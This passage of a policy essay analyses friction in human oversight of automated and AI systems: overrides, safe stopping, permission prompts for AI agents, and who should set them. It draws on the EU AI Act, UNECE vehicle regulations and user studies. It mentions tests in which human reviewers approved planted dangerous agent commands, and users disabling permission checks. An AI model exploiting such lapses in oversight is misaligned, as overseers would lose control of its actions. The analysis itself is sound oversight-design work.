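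These clauses could make Article 14 measurable if the final standard sets limits and testing methods. A clause on reaction time could specify a number of seconds, or it could let developers choose their own limit and justify it, as Regulation No. 157 does for steering force. Letting developers choose would suit more kinds of system but make the systems harder to compare.

### Rules for setting friction

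Designers often lack the figures for a full loss calculation, so simple rules could help. Five plausible ones all have exceptions.

Stopping a system should be easier than starting it. Under Regulation No. 157, lane keeping can start only if several conditions are met, including that the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened and the car is on a suitable road, but the driver can turn it off with one deliberate action. Stopping abruptly can be dangerous, though. A car that suddenly stopped steering on a motorway could crash, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a database could leave it unusable. Article 14 therefore requires a safe halt. The order to stop should still be easy to give, even if stopping safely takes longer.

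Friction could also increase when an action is harder to undo. A bank might release a refundable payment after one tap but ask questions about a transfer it can't recover. This rule is little help when both choices could do permanent harm. In Philadelphia, giving a patient the antibiotic risked serious bleeding, while withholding it risked a serious infection. Adding friction to either choice would favour the other without showing which was safer. The rule also has to apply to the right action. Stopping an agent that is deleting files should take almost no effort, even though deleting them should take some.

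A third rule is that harm to other people can justify limiting overrides. Xcel made this argument for locking thermostats during a power shortage. Regulation No. 157 allows a much narrower limit. A car may reduce or ignore a driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. During an emergency manoeuvre, it may also delay turning off lane keeping until the danger has passed.

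Nearly everything people do affects someone else, and an organisation that limits overrides may benefit from doing so. A utility that can lock thermostats whenever it declares an emergency has less reason to pay for spare generating capacity. This power would be harder to abuse if the utility published the conditions for locking thermostats in advance and a regulator checked whether it followed them.

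The delayed treatments in Philadelphia support a rule that every hard stop needs a fast exception. But an exception that is rarely needed may mainly let mistakes through. Suppose only one in 1,000 blocked drug orders is justified, and doctors use the exception for 5% of the others. The exception would then let through about 50 dangerous orders for each patient it helped. Requiring an on-call pharmacist to approve exceptions could stop some of those orders, but the hospital would have to pay for overnight coverage.

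Finally, a person with a lasting preference should only have to express it once. The Dutch court applied this principle to Meta's feeds. But a setting can outlast the preference behind it. A programmer might turn off an agent's permission prompts for one tedious job and forget to turn them back on. The model of optimal defaults in savings plans suggests that people who procrastinate will be especially slow to change a setting that is only slightly wrong.

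Under Regulation No. 157, lane keeping is off by default each time the driver starts the engine. Designers could let restrictions on a system last indefinitely but make extra permissions expire. This would protect people who forget to withdraw a permission, but it would annoy those with good reason to trust the system, who would have to keep renewing the same one.

### Deliberate friction on accepting

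Designers can also add friction to accepting AI output, so that people think before relying on it. *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (Collins, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 100 people, who answered 60 multiple-choice questions on foreign policy, mathematics, computer science and biology, and could press a button to see a language model's answer.

In the friction group, people who had beaten the model on a topic in a short quiz had to press a second button to see its answers on that topic. A message asking whether they really wanted to see the answer included estimates of how many questions out of ten they and the model would get right.

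The friction group looked at the model's answers significantly less often, and their accuracy barely changed. They also looked less often in biology, where nobody had done well enough on the quiz to get the second button. The model had done at least as well as every one of them in biology, so some may have given up useful help.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the extra click from that of the message. The result in biology suggests the message mattered, because people looked less often even without an extra click. People in the friction group also gave lower estimates of the model's accuracy on every topic. Collins and colleagues find it encouraging that people worked more independently without doing noticeably worse. That makes sense for a school, but a company that wanted fewer errors would have gained little.

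In more recent tests of permission prompts for AI agents, Anthropic's testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands. In Yan's experiment, where the prompts described out-of-scope actions in plain language, people who reviewed every action refused most of the out-of-scope ones. Making people pause may therefore help only if they understand what they are approving, but testing this would require varying only the prompts' wording.

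Friction on accepting an automated system's actions can take a lot of time because it also slows down correct actions. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, and a five-second check on each one catches four extra errors. The checks take 83 minutes, or about 21 minutes per error caught. If the designers could limit the checks to the 50 riskiest actions and still catch two of those errors, the time would fall to about two minutes per error caught, but the other two errors would be missed.

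The EU AI Act adds friction to accepting a match from remote biometric identification, such as identifying someone in a crowd from their face. Under Article 14, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the organisation acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border control, among other uses. If each reviewer independently caught 60% of false matches, two reviewers would catch 84%. They would catch fewer if the same lookalikes fooled both of them.

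A more accurate system may not reduce the number of errors that get through. If a system's error rate halves from 2% to 1%, but people trust it more and catch only 20% of its errors instead of 60%, uncorrected errors stay at 0.8% of its actions. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver assistance, recognises that drivers may supervise a system less as it improves. It therefore requires cars to monitor whether drivers are engaged, for example by checking their hands or eyes. If a driver ignores the warnings, the car must eventually stop. But this monitoring can't directly detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is also thinking about it.

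### Who should set the level

In the bank example, suppose the bank refunds all scam victims. The bank would lose least by requiring a phone call, because it would pay only $3,000 in refunds. Customers would lose least with a single tap, because blocked payments and effort would cost them only about $2,340. Neither would choose the option of asking questions, even though it has the lowest combined loss.

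Users know best what they want, but they feel the effort of a check immediately, while the harm it prevents may be rare or fall on someone else. For example, some Claude Code users turn off nearly all permission checks. That may be sensible for someone working on files they can easily replace, but it is riskier on a company's live database.

*Deployers*, the organisations that use an AI system, know how it fits into their work. According to VDE, a German technical association, the AI Act requires them to assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee high-risk systems, and to suspend use when risks or malfunctions arise. But an employer that bought the software to save staff time saves less when employees stop to check or override it. The employer can discourage both through targets and discipline without changing the software, as the plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case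 allege.

Developers can build better controls and compare how people use them across many customers. Their incentives depend on the product. A social media company may earn more if people stay in the profiled feed, and a company selling AI agents may benefit if customers let the agents work longer. But a serious accident could hurt sales, which gives developers a reason to make stopping easy, at least where customers would blame them for the harm.

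Regulators are best placed to protect people who neither bought the system nor chose to use it. But they work slowly and often depend on industry for technical evidence, as UNECE did when manufacturers tested the 50-newton limit. A precise limit can become outdated as products change, while a vague requirement lets companies decide how easy an override should be. Companies may prefer precise limits because they make compliance easier to prove, which could help explain OICA's proposal in 2016.

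In cars, regulators limit the force an override can require, manufacturers design the controls, and drivers decide when to use them. For AI agents, regulators could limit how long it may take to stop an agent, while deployers decide which actions need approval and users set their own preferences within those limits. Applying the same limit to every agent would be harder than applying one to every car, because all cars have a steering wheel in front of the driver. Someone may start an agent on a laptop and later notice a problem on a phone, so regulators would also have to decide where the stop control must be available.
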